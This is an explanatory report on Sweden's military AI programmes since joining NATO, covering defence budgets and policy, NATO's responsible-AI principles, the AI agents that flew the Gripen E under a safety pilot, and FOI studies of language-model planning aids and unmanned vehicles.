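# Swedish military AI since NATO accession

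## How Sweden organises military AI and what NATO membership changed

Sweden joined the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) on 7 March 2024, after about two hundred years outside military alliances. It is one of the few small countries that build their own fighter aircraft. Its work on military AI includes software that helps staff officers draft plans, research on groups of drones, and AI agents (software that takes in a situation and chooses actions) that have flown the Gripen E fighter. A few state agencies and the aircraft maker Saab are central to this work, much of which began before Sweden joined NATO. NATO's own effect is hard to judge because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to both Sweden's membership and the rearmament that came with it.

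Sweden joined NATO with an advanced industry and a small force. In the mid-1980s it could mobilise 850,000 military personnel and took in around 50,000 conscripts a year, according to *A Fertile Soil for AI?* by Finlan (2023), a professor at the Swedish Defence University. Two decades of cuts followed the Cold War. The Swedish Defence Commission (2024), a cross-party forum where members of parliament prepare defence policy, proposed training at least 10,000 conscripts a year by 2030, a fifth of the old intake. Spending was already rising before accession, when the 2024 budget added more than SEK 27 billion (very roughly US$2.7 billion) to military defence, according to the Swedish Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Direction for Defence Innovation*.

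### From a military need to a system in service

Work on a language model for battle planning illustrates the division of labour. Staff officers in the Armed Forces have to produce usable battle plans quickly, and a language model might help them. The Armed Forces therefore commissioned the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), a government agency that does research for the armed forces and civil defence, to work on one. FOI adapted a language model to the Armed Forces' method for planning under time pressure and tried it in two studies with a total of 71 participants, the trade outlet Nordic Defence Sector reports in *FOI*. Research of this kind produces a prototype and some findings about its limits, but much work remains before a brigade has equipment it can use.

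Each year the Armed Forces send the government a budget request. The government decides how much of it to put into the Budget Bill, and the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, votes on the appropriation for the year. Because military equipment takes years to deliver, the Riksdag also votes on a ceiling for orders that fall due later. In its report *Utgiftsområde 6 Försvar och samhällets krisberedskap*, the Riksdag's defence committee (Försvarsutskottet) backed about SEK 225 billion for defence and civil crisis preparedness together for 2026. It also backed orders that, with earlier commitments, will need up to SEK 341 billion in future appropriations. After the vote, the government issues appropriation directions, which give each agency its tasks and financial limits for the year.

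A separate agency, the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV), buys equipment for the Armed Forces. It turns their request into a procurement plan, signs contracts with Saab or another company, tests the delivered systems and hands them over. FMV's *Upphandlingsplan ur LäsU BU27*, which follows from the request for 2027, includes unmanned aircraft for reconnaissance, fire direction and attack in its plan for the army. Once a system is in service, the Armed Forces train their units on it and are responsible for how they use it.

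### Automation, autonomy, decision support and the law

*Automation* means that a machine follows a fixed rule written in advance. A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed on a set course is automated, and it needs no AI. *Autonomy* means that the machine determines how to reach a goal in circumstances nobody scripted, as when software flying a fighter selects the next turn. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a system can navigate autonomously while a person controls every shot. In *AI decision support*, which includes FOI's planning model, software sorts, summarises or recommends, and an officer decides. The border between support and autonomy is less clear in practice, because an operator who has only four seconds to object to a target proposed by a program may have little influence over the decision.

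International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to weapons with and without AI. Attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing the weapon that endangers civilians least. The law bans outright any weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering.

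Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review the legality of each new weapon, and Sweden has had a standing delegation for such reviews since 1974. These legal duties all fall on people and states, so a commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to foresee its behaviour well enough to make the judgements the law requires. That is harder with software that learned its behaviour in simulation than with a fixed mechanism. States, including Sweden, are still arguing at the UN about how much human control this requires.

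### Policy and money since 2023

Finlan's study is a useful baseline because it dates from after Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 but before accession. Finlan thought the conditions for defence AI were about as good as they could be. Swedish defence researchers had looked at AI as early as the 1980s, and Saab was already building it into deployable systems. But military thinking about how to use AI was "very much at an early stage", with little debate about ethics, and autonomous platforms were not yet a large area of development for the Armed Forces. The one major risk Finlan saw was that the Armed Forces might put AI off because they had to rebuild their units, bases and equipment.

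Policy documents since then mostly mention AI as one item on a list. In the strategic direction of 2024, the Ministry of Defence grouped it with quantum technology, autonomous systems, additive manufacturing and space as "emerging and disruptive technologies". The ministry's main argument was that civilian companies now lead in these fields, so the defence agencies must learn to find and adopt civilian products quickly. The funding was modest. A programme run by the Armed Forces and Vinnova, the state innovation agency, was to get SEK 60 million a year. FOI got SEK 50 million in 2024 for a group that develops and tests applications of the new technologies, with SEK 75 million and SEK 100 million planned for the next two years. The government also told FMV to report on how its purchasing could encourage innovation. The direction contains no rule on which decisions a machine may take. It did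 not result from NATO membership, since the government launched the underlying initiative in early 2023 and the ministry still described accession as a future event.

The Defence Commission reported seven weeks after accession and put more emphasis on speed. It wanted military units to get new technology as quickly as possible, and procurement methods that would allow this. It also said that a strong domestic defence industry is in Sweden's interest and that the Riksdag should decide how the country obtains fighter aircraft in future. Its main proposals concern brigades, air defence, ships and ammunition, so AI would benefit mainly from faster procurement in general.

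A defence industry strategy followed in June 2025, focused on production, innovation and cooperation, according to Regeringskansliet's budget slides, *Presentationsbilder från pressträffen den 15 september*. The industry association SOFF (2026) recalled a year later that it had welcomed the strategy as a historic step but asked for clearer direction to the agencies. In February 2026 the government adopted a national AI strategy to bring Sweden into the world's top ten in AI, according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden’s AI Strategy in five minutes* (2026).

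The Swedish Armed Forces (Försvarsmakten) do not appear to have published their own AI strategy. The best public guide to what they want is their budget request for 2027, submitted in February (Försvarsmakten, 2026). In it, they say AI strengthens decision support by analysing large amounts of data quickly. They list their use of AI, alongside electronic warfare and digitalisation, among the areas they will develop and prioritise. They discuss drone warfare at greater length, describing it as a decisive part of military operations for the foreseeable future.

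On 18 June 2026 the government announced a larger investment, SEK 5 billion for technology meant to help soldiers and officers act faster, in Regeringskansliet's *Stor satsning moderniserar Försvarsmaktens krigföring* (2026). According to Nordic Defence Sector's *The government invests five billion in AI and 5G*, about half goes to command and control systems and AI models, about SEK 1 billion to a Swedish cloud for sensitive data with AI built in, and SEK 1.5 billion to 5G, satellite links, networks and encryption. The cloud is modelled on Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system. The government expects the package to cut the time from detecting an enemy to engaging it from hours to minutes, and to bring new tools into use one to two years sooner. No public trial has yet shown that it can do either. If the time to engage an enemy does fall to minutes, the people using the decision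 support will also have much less time to decide.

It is impossible to tell how much of the SEK 5 billion is for AI, because the largest item combines AI models with command systems. The whole package is fifty times the sum provisionally planned for FOI's technology group in 2026. The money came from a 2025 authorisation of SEK 25 billion for purchases the government can make when an opportunity arises, so it did not add to planned spending. In January, the government had also decided to spend more than SEK 4 billion on unmanned systems for combat units, with deliveries between 2026 and 2028 (Government Offices of Sweden, *More than SEK 5.3 billion to enhance drone and space capabilities*, 2026). That sum is a poor measure of AI spending because a person may steer an unmanned drone throughout its flight.

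Finlan's worry about priorities looks about half right. Defence appropriations rose by SEK 26.6 billion, or 18 per cent, in the 2026 Budget Bill, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Sweden announces record defence budget increase*. The new defence innovation unit in the same budget started with SEK 6 million, according to the magazine Rivista Italiana Difesa. Conventional rebuilding comes first, and AI has done best where it speeds up something the Armed Forces were going to buy anyway, above all command systems. Some AI work gets no new money. On 3 September 2026 the government ordered the signals intelligence agency, FRA, to start a pilot of AI-supported cyber defence for essential services (Försvarsdepartementet, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten att analysera och påbörja utvecklingen*, 2026). FRA and the Armed Forces have to do the work within their existing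 budgets, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FRA and the Swedish Armed Forces to develop AI against cyber threats*.

The election of 13 September 2026 has not changed the policy so far. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson's bloc lost its majority, but the Centre Party changed sides, and a new minority government took office on 4 December. Its four parties hold 136 of 349 seats, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026). Johnson and Ringstrom (2026) reported for Reuters in *Sweden’s new government to prioritise long-term growth, prime minister says* that Pål Jonson stays on as defence minister and that Kristersson has promised to continue rearmament.

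The budget for 2027 is less secure. The Riksdag votes on it in the week after the government took office, and the Sweden Democrats, on whose support the government relies, have said they will vote against it. Their dispute with the Centre Party is over who gets to negotiate policy, not over defence. All parties in the Riksdag agreed in June 2025 that Sweden needs to rearm rapidly (Government Offices of Sweden, *Cross-party agreement on historic rearmament*, 2025). Rejecting the budget would therefore probably delay new defence money more than reduce it.

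### What membership added

On joining, Sweden came under NATO's principles of responsible use for military AI. The allies adopted them in October 2021 and kept them when they revised their AI strategy in July 2024. There are six:

- **Lawfulness:** allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including IHL.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** people exercise judgement and care, and human responsibility for the outcome is clear.
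- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand and audit how an application works.
- **Reliability:** each application has a well-defined use, and allies test its safety and robustness for that use.
- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** allies take steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

NATO's principles of responsible use for AI are political commitments that no inspector or court enforces, and they do not ban autonomous weapons. They changed little in Sweden's legal obligations, because international humanitarian law and the duty to review new weapons already bound it. The principles of reliability and governability may have more effect in practice, because the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV) can turn them into contract requirements.

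Membership also gave Sweden access to NATO's innovation bodies. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps companies, many of them civilian, develop and test technology for military problems. The NATO Innovation Fund invests in start-ups with defence potential. Before accession, the government decided to join the fund if invited, at an estimated cost of EUR 40 million over 15 years, and Sweden is now one of its 24 state investors. For DIANA, the Armed Forces and Vinnova recommended one accelerator and four test centres for Sweden to offer the network. These bodies give small Swedish firms a way into a larger market, but Sweden's contribution to the fund, at less than EUR 3 million a year, will do little to shape Swedish military AI.

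NATO membership shows most clearly in the defence budget. In April 2024 the Defence Commission expected its proposals to bring military spending to about 2.6 per cent of GDP in 2030. In June 2025 the allies agreed in The Hague to spend at least 3.5 per cent on military needs, plus 1.5 per cent on related investments. Sweden's 2026 budget reached 3.1 per cent, and the government aims to reach 3.5 per cent by 2030, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Tidö parties increase defense appropriations by 26 billion*. Sweden would surely have rearmed outside NATO too, given the war in Ukraine and a policy shift that began with the 2015 defence bill, but the 3.5 per cent target comes from the alliance.

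NATO now also influences what the money buys. Allied ministers set new capability targets for each member in June 2025, and Försvarsmakten allocates its funds to meet as many of Sweden's targets as possible. The government told the Defence Commission (Försvarsberedningen) to start from the same targets in its next report, due by 20 November 2026, according to the commission's *Skarpt läge* (2026). NATO keeps the targets classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many call for AI.

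The targets are most likely to affect AI projects through interoperability, the ability to work with allied forces and their systems. Before accession, the defence bills of 2015 and 2020 already combined national defence with closer cooperation so that Swedish forces could operate with others. Membership has made the requirement stricter. By 2030 Försvarsmakten wants to plan and lead operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces, both nationally and within NATO. That depends on a shared picture of the battlefield, and it expects AI analysis to help with this. It also plans to have a permanent site in Sweden ready by 2032 for Commander Task Force Baltic, a NATO naval command that Sweden will take turns leading. AI tools for such a headquarters will have to handle both Swedish and allied data.

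## AI agents that fly the Gripen E fighter

Sweden's best-known work on military AI is software that can fly the Gripen E, Saab's newest fighter, in mock combat. Centaur, an AI agent from the German defence company Helsing, took control of a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea in May and June 2025. In November 2026 Saab disclosed that it had also flown its own agents. Both companies have focused on beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, in which pilots fight with sensors and long-range missiles before they can see each other.

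### Air combat as a decision problem

The hard decisions in beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat are about timing. A missile launched from far away has little speed left when it arrives, so a target that turns round may outrun it. A missile launched from closer in is much harder to escape, but by then the opponent has probably fired too. After launch, the pilot usually has to keep the radar on the target and send the missile updates until the missile's seeker takes over, which limits how far the pilot can turn away from any missile fired in return. Neither pilot knows for certain whether the other has fired. Peter Nilsson, head of Saab's Advanced Programs unit, likened BVR combat to "supersonic chess", as Felstead (2025) reports in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*.

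*AI on wings*, a slide deck by Nilsson (2025), gives the fullest public account of how Saab and Helsing set up the problem. Two aircraft with missiles fight inside a fixed area, each supported by its own early-warning aircraft outside the area. Each side aims to win the fight "if possible". Centaur receives the fighter's own sensor data, a combined picture from sources such as the early-warning aircraft, the mission plan, the rules of engagement and any tasks from commanders. Its outputs cover navigation and manoeuvring, target engagement, and communication with other aircraft.

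Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, in which software acts many times in simulation and good results earn a reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, and a neural network (the "policy") turns it into an action. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that early rewards count a little more than late ones.

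An agent's tactics depend heavily on the rewards used to train it. Suppose it gets +1 for shooting down its opponent, −1 for being shot down and 0 if both survive. If it would win 60 per cent of its fights and lose the rest, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, which is better than the 0 it gets for running away. If being shot down scores −2 instead, the same fights are worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and training will produce an agent that runs away. Choosing the reward therefore involves judging how many aircraft an air force is willing to lose. Nilsson raises the same issue on one of the closing slides: "Tactics?... Air Force or Industry?" Neither company has published the reward it used.

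The agent also needs an opponent to practise against. In self-play it fights copies of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does and nobody has to write good tactics in advance. However, an agent can become very good at beating its own style and still be vulnerable to a tactic that its copies never tried. For this reason, developers often keep older versions as opponents, but a real enemy may still do something that none of them did.

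People at Saab checked the results every week. According to Nilsson's slides, Helsing trained a new version for three to four days, then Saab tested it in an environment such as the Gripen simulator and sent its findings back to Helsing for the next version.

### How much did Centaur practise?

The companies have given several figures for Centaur's training. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, estimated that the version that flew had trained for the equivalent of about 50 pilot years. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* gives more than 500,000 flight hours, citing Helsing's website. The table converts years to hours on the assumption that the simulated aircraft flies day and night.

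| Figure | Simulated hours | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 50 years, the version that flew (Felstead) | 438,000 | "a few hours" |
| About 30 years per weekly version (Nilsson) | 263,000 | 3–4 days |
| More than 500,000 hours (GovConExec) | 500,000 | not given |
| A further 150 years by October 2025 (Nilsson) | 1.3 million | not given |

The first three are roughly consistent if "pilot years" means years of non-stop flying, since 500,000 hours is 57 such years. They are not consistent if it means years of a career, because a fighter pilot may fly about 200 hours a year, and 50 years of that would come to only 10,000 hours.

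The computing times are harder to reconcile. Simulating 30 years in three to four days requires running roughly 2,700 to 3,700 times faster than real time, whereas simulating 50 years in, say, five hours would require running nearly 90,000 times faster. Helsing may have used more computers for the final version, or Bordes may have been imprecise. Hours of practice are a poor measure of skill anyway, because an agent flies badly for much of its early training.

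### Why integration took months

The Gripen E keeps mission software separate from flight-critical software, so new software that steers the aircraft avoids much of the long safety certification it would need on most fighters. The flight-critical software keeps the aircraft stable and within its physical limits, and an error in it could cause a crash within seconds. The mission software handles sensors, displays, navigation and tactics. Nilsson's slides show mission applications on top of a service layer that separates them from the hardware, so engineers can replace one application without rebuilding the rest.

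Centaur was installed on the mission side of the Gripen E's avionics. Johan Segertoft, head of Saab's Gripen business unit, said that it sits in "the heart of the avionics platform", without a separate computer, and communicates with the flight control system. In an arrangement like this, the agent can request a hard turn, and the flight control software, which Saab has already certified, calculates how to move the control surfaces. This protects the aircraft from requests it cannot physically carry out, but not from a bad tactical decision or from flying towards another aircraft, so the test still needed a pilot.

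Saab says this design let it use a standard aircraft in ordinary controlled airspace. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) notes that the US Air Force had already flown an AI-controlled fighter against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, but in a close-range dogfight and using the X-62A, a one-off research aircraft. Segertoft insisted that the Gripen was "not a test aircraft", while AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) calls it a trials aircraft. Both can be true if Saab uses the airframe for trials but fits it with the same computers and software as the Gripens it delivers.

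The claim of "less than six months" depends on the start date used. Nilsson's timeline runs from a kick-off on 1 January 2025 to take-off on 28 May, just under five months. Nilsson also told reporters that "the real work started in April", eight weeks before the flight. But the teams had first met in 2024, and Helsing had been developing Centaur since 2023. In less than half a year, the teams adapted an existing agent to an aircraft that already had suitable software and simulators, which is still fast for military aviation.

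### Project Beyond

Saab and Helsing announced their partnership at a London arms fair in September 2023, six months before Sweden joined NATO. As part of the deal, Saab invested €75 million for a 5 per cent stake in Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. The two companies presented Project Beyond, their plan to put Helsing's AI on the Gripen E, in Berlin on 6 November 2024, as Jennings (2024) reported in *Saab, Helsing partner to get AI on Gripen E combat aircraft*. FMV paid for the whole project through Sweden's studies of what should follow the Gripen. Nothing in the project's funding or timing suggests that NATO was the cause.

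According to Nilsson's slides, the project's main goal was to get an AI agent into a series-built Gripen and fly it within six months. The other goal was to find out whether such an agent could beat a human in BVR combat "for real".

Three flights took place between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human pilot and tracked it with live sensor data, according to Saab (2025). The opponents on the first two were presumably simulated, since Saab mentions a real one only for the third. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* says the first two flights took place "via a simulator". This is probably a garbled reference to simulated opponents, because Saab and Helsing both say that a Gripen E took off with Centaur on 28 May.

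The team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angle at which the aircraft met. In some runs it also cut off command-and-control data, leaving Centaur with less information about the battle than usual. This was the most useful variation, because an enemy would try to jam the links that carry that data. Saab has not published how much worse Centaur did without it.

A human pilot sat in the Gripen E throughout, switched Centaur on and could take back control at any time. One of the pilots was Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer.

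Centaur flew the aircraft and recommended firing, but the pilot decided whether to fire. Saab's English release says Centaur cued the pilot to fire, and the Swedish version says it gave the pilot instructions to fire. Helsing (2025) wrote that it "gave fire commands to the pilot". The trade press dropped "to the pilot", so Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says Centaur "issued fire commands" against the other Gripen, which sounds as though the software launched the missiles. TWZ reports that the weapons were simulated.

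That division of labour was a choice for these tests. Nilsson's diagram of Centaur includes target engagement among the software's outputs, so the design does not depend on a human to fire. States are debating at the UN whether a version that fired by itself would count as an autonomous weapon.

### Who won?

Nilsson gave the result as "50/50…in May" on a slide from October 2025. This is the only public result, and it is hard to interpret without the number of engagements. If there were ten and Centaur won five, its true win rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 80 per cent. It is also unclear whether the score includes engagements against the simulated opponents.

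The aircraft were not equal either. The human pilot flew a Gripen D, an older model with an older type of radar, and Saab has not said whether the team limited the Gripen E to make the contest fair. A draw would be less impressive if the AI agent had the better aircraft. But this was Centaur's first week in the air, and software trained only in simulation often does much worse at first in the real world.

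Helsing describes Centaur as having "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in complex missions. A 50/50 result would roughly support that claim for this one scenario. Wandt went further and said that some pilots would still have a chance against an AI-supported opponent "but that will change fast". The published results do not show this, though it may well be right given how quickly AI agents have improved elsewhere. Neither company has released win rates for each condition, a list of failures, or the number of times the safety pilot took over. The number of takeovers would be especially useful because it would show how often a trained pilot thought the agent was about to do something dangerous.

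Saab planned more flights for the rest of 2025, and Nilsson spoke of later simulated fights between two AI-enabled Gripens and two crewed opponents. The companies are still developing Centaur together, but they do not appear to have published results from any later tests.

### Saab's own agents

On 3 November 2026 Saab announced a family of AI agents built in-house. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) reports that one of them had controlled a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios. According to AIN, the trials also covered tasks such as assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and judging the damage after an attack.

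It is not clear when Saab began flying its own agents. AIN reports that Saab has been testing them in the air for around two years, while *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) gives 2025 as the start. The later date seems more likely, because Nilsson's slides describe the Centaur flight of 28 May 2025 as the world's first with AI in a fully certified series aircraft in controlled airspace. That description would be odd if Saab's own agent had flown in the same type of aircraft months earlier.

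There is less public evidence for these agents than for Centaur. Saab has not given the number of flights, the opponents, the results or the division of labour between agent and pilot. But it has shown that it can build and fly such an agent without Helsing. That matters to Sweden because a combat agent's tactics are sensitive, and a government may not want to depend on a foreign company for them.

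Saab trains the agents in what it calls the AI Fighter Pilot Academy, a set of simulators, software tools and procedures. Developers start from a defined military need, train an agent in simulation, test it under difficult conditions such as degraded data, and collect evidence that it is safe before it flies. As part of the academy, Saab also works on language models that would let a pilot and an agent communicate. Nilsson told reporters that Saab had shown such flights were possible and that the harder question was how to make them "a dependable capability".

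### A billion hours

The academy's newest resource is a supercomputer in Linköping with 1,152 Nvidia graphics processors. It belongs to Sferical AI, a company Saab founded in 2025 with AstraZeneca, Ericsson, the bank SEB and Wallenberg Investments. Nilsson says Saab could previously scale one hour of simulator flying to 1,200 hours and can now scale it to a billion. AIN instead reports that Saab can run a one-hour flight test a billion times "in the same period".

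If that period is an hour, the claim is extraordinary. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of flying. Each GPU would have to simulate about 868,000 hours of flight per hour, more than 700 times the rate of Saab's whole earlier setup. Each simulated second would get 1.15 microseconds of one GPU's time.

A GPU of this class performs very roughly 80 trillion ordinary calculations a second at its peak, which allows about 90 million for each simulated second. If the agents make ten decisions per simulated second, each decision gets about 9 million calculations. These have to cover the movement of two aircraft and their missiles, both radars and both agents' neural networks, not counting the learning itself. A simple simulation with small networks could fit within that limit, but a detailed model of radar signals and jamming could not, nor could the Gripen's real avionics software.

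The figure of a billion simulated flight hours per hour is probably either a theoretical maximum or applies to a heavily simplified simulator. Saab mentioned only millions of simulated flight hours in its announcement, according to Evertiq's *Saab testar AI-styrd luftstrid med Gripen E* (2026), and at a billion per hour, five million would take 18 seconds.

Simplified simulators are still useful because developers can train an agent quickly in a rough model, then test it in a detailed one and finally in the air. But more training in the rough model cannot correct the model's errors. If the model makes an enemy missile slightly too easy to dodge, the agent will learn to rely on that error more the longer it trains. A lack of data on real Russian radars, missiles and pilot behavior may well limit these agents more than a lack of computing power does. Saab has published nothing on how closely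 its simulations match its test flights.

The new machine played little part in training the agents that have already flown. According to AIN, Saab trained mostly on conventional processors until recently, and these were enough to bring agents to what it considers a deployable standard. Sferical AI should mainly make training faster, for example by letting Saab retrain an agent in hours after pilots find a weakness. It also keeps the training in Sweden, although the chips are American.

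### Ready for what?

At the briefing on 30 October 2026, Nilsson said the agents were ready for operational deployment. According to AIN, the only hold-up is the ability of FMV and the air force to absorb them, a process Nilsson thought could take "months, or single digits of years". Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reported the shorter timeline, with operational testing or use within months.

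"Ready" here means that the seller considers its product finished. Most of the evidence on whether it is would come from the work of bringing the product into the air force. FMV would have to test the agents independently and decide what evidence is enough for software that nobody can check line by line. The air force would have to choose which tactics it wants, train pilots to work with an agent and decide when they may overrule it. Sweden would also have to review the legality of any agent that takes part in an attack. "Single digits of years" could mean as many as nine. A limited trial with an air force unit within a year or so seems plausible, since the aircraft can already run the software. Routine use in combat units is likely to take longer.

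Segertoft has said that the pilot will remain the commander of the Gripen, while an agent frees the pilot's attention for other tasks. Saab is also planning uncrewed aircraft, and in August 2026 it showed a full-scale model of one, the A3-001, at an air show near Linköping. The company intends to fly uncrewed demonstrators shaped like fighters before 2030 (Saab, 2026). The A3 is a separate concept for the mid-2030s that depends on Sweden deciding to build on the current work. Army Recognition had earlier reported that Saab planned to complete a first flying demonstrator in 2026, under a concept contract that about 270 Saab employees were working on.

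The Swedish government aims to choose a successor to the Gripen E by 2031. *Saab teases future fighter concepts for Sweden* (Jennings, 2025) reports six designs on Saab's display board, some crewed and some uncrewed, but Sweden has not committed to any of them. An uncrewed fighter would have no safety pilot on board, so before choosing one, Sweden will need to know how often the pilots in the Gripen trials had to take over from the AI agent.

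## FOI research on staff planning, drones and human control

Much of FOI's published research on military AI concerns the people who use it. In its best-documented experiment, officers planned battles with the help of a language model.

### A language model for battle planning

The officers used *Planering under tidspress* (PUT), or planning under time pressure, which Peter Thunholm developed at what was then the Swedish National Defence College. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, Thunholm argued that a planning process should contain only steps that add something necessary to the decision, because the opponent is planning too. The staff works out what the higher commander wants and what the situation allows, and sets criteria for a successful plan. It then drafts a course of action, plays it through against the enemy's likely responses and adjusts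 it before the commander decides. Traditional methods require staffs to formally compare several courses of action, while PUT lets a hurried staff concentrate on one. The risk is that the staff settles on its first idea, and officers who have never fought a war have little experience to help them recognise a bad one.

FOI's tool takes written instructions and answers in text. FOI first tried it at the specialist officer training programme in Halmstad and then on the Army Tactical Course in Skövde. The researchers surveyed the 71 participants, observed them at work and interviewed them in focus groups.

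Many officers expected a lot of the tool, and it met some of their expectations, according to Nordic Defence Sector. It was most useful for quickly searching and summarising orders, manuals and regulations. Several participants also liked having something to try ideas on, which might help a staff that has settled on a plan too early. But participants found it hard to write good instructions, and many thought checking the answers took too long.

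The complaint about checking is serious because the method is meant to save time. Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to read and summarise an order. If the model takes one minute, but the officer spends 10 minutes writing the instruction and 30 checking the result, the task takes 41 minutes. The model may be more useful at higher headquarters, which receive more text than anyone can read, because some of that text might otherwise go unread. FOI concluded that language models can already support tactical planning, particularly at those higher levels.

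The tool did worst with maps and images, a major weakness because a ground battle plan is mostly about which units go where. Commercial models have improved so fast that they may already handle maps better than they did in the studies. Zackarias Alenljung, a research engineer at FOI, said future tools need to be part of a digital command system that receives data from battlefield sensors. FOI's use of commercial models also created a security problem, because an officer who types an order into an outside company's service may reveal the plan.

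The studies cannot show whether the officers made better plans with the tool. Surveys, observation and focus groups show how people used it and what they thought of it, but an officer may like a fluent answer that is wrong. Nordic Defence Sector mentions no comparison group that planned without the model and no scoring of the finished plans. A stronger test would randomly assign staffs to plan with or without the tool, time them, and have experienced officers grade the plans without knowing which staffs had used it.

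In a Swedish-Norwegian exercise in June 2025, three teams of master's students at the Norwegian Defence University College worked on the same military problem to test three planning methods, according to the Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025). With only three teams, a better plan may reflect a stronger team rather than a better method. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how AI affects the planning process, how participants perceive it and whether it is useful in teaching.

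### Models that combine text, images and sound

Multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data at once, are the obvious solution to the problem with maps. Typically, one part of the network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and other parts do the same for a recording or a sentence. Training gives related items similar numbers, so the sound of a tank's engine is represented much like a picture of a tank, and the model can use both.

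According to Nordic Defence Sector, FOI's report *Introduction to Multimodal Models* covers uses such as analysing satellite images and battlefield sounds and determining positions. Co-author Edward Tjörnhammar called such models promising for complex environments like the battlefield but still resource-intensive. Their resource demands matter more in a vehicle with limited power and a jammed data link than in a headquarters with a data centre.

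Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a camera misses 20 per cent of enemy vehicles and a microphone misses 30 per cent, only 6 per cent escape both if their errors are independent. But the same artillery barrage can block the camera's view with smoke and drown out the microphone with noise. In the worst case, the microphone misses every vehicle the camera misses, so the two together still miss 20 per cent.

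An enemy has good reason to cause such failures. Decoys and camouflage, long used against human observers, can also fool a trained model, sometimes in ways a person would notice at once. An enemy can also feed a system false data or behave in ways the training data did not cover. A model's accuracy in peacetime tests is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against an enemy trying to deceive it.

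Tjörnhammar's main worry was that people make fewer moral decisions as more decisions in the chain become autonomous. FOI wants developers to take this into account while they build military AI. That is difficult because, as FOI also notes, commercial products often come first.

### Wargames about command

FOI has used a board game to study commanders whose forces include uncrewed vehicles. Few such vehicles are in service, so researchers cannot simply watch a company fight with them. FOI's *UNI-KASS* describes a game of mechanised warfare played on hexagonal tiles of varying terrain. A game takes about an hour and a half, and administrators use probabilities to work out which enemy units a side detects and how each exchange of fire ends.

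*Consequences for Command and Control of Semi-Autonomous Systems for Mechanized Warfare*, by Oskarsson, Svenmarck and colleagues, reports on four workshops, each with three to seven officers from the Swedish Land Warfare Centre. In each workshop, the officers planned, played and reviewed two games. The first workshop dealt with a platoon and the second with a company.

The third workshop compared levels of autonomy. In the first game, unmanned vehicles could move to a position, search an area and fire on command. In the second, they could also cross different kinds of terrain, search in relation to the company's position, follow a path undetected and carry out orders given earlier. The fourth workshop added a heavy unmanned combat vehicle with speed, weapons and armour similar to those of a crewed infantry fighting vehicle. It was used first in a delaying battle and then in a counter-attack.

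The heavy unmanned vehicle could do most of what the crewed one does and take larger risks, but it was worse at detecting the enemy. Deciding who should command it was harder, because platoon, company and battalion commanders already have too much to do. A company could get a separate command vehicle for its unmanned systems, but the researchers wondered whether that would be "just another platoon". They suggested that commanders give the same high-level orders as they give to platoon commanders and leave the details to an operator, so the army would still need people to run the vehicle.

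The extra autonomy in the third workshop made little difference, yet Oskarsson and colleagues concluded that these vehicles cannot be used efficiently without semi-autonomous functions, such as navigation and searching along a path. The board game may explain the mismatch, because players move each piece by hand whether or not the vehicle it represents can drive itself. The game therefore does not capture most of the work that autonomous driving would save.

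The other results also depend on the design. The researchers set the odds of detecting an enemy, so the heavy vehicle's poor detection may partly reflect their assumptions. At most 28 officers took part in the workshops, and the results are best read as organised expert opinion. The workshops did not settle which decisions a commander should hand to an operator or a machine. FOI had the game by 2022, so this research began before Sweden joined NATO.

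### Lessons from Ukraine

FOI has also analysed drones and other remotely controlled systems in the ground war in Ukraine. According to Nordic Defence Sector, FOI found that even technically limited systems are very effective when soldiers adapt their methods to them. New designs go from drawing to use within weeks. Drones monitor so much of the battlefield that moving supplies or wounded soldiers has become high-risk, and Ukraine increasingly wants to use remotely controlled ground vehicles for this work. Such vehicles had played a limited role, but Ukraine planned to acquire 15,000 of them in 2025.

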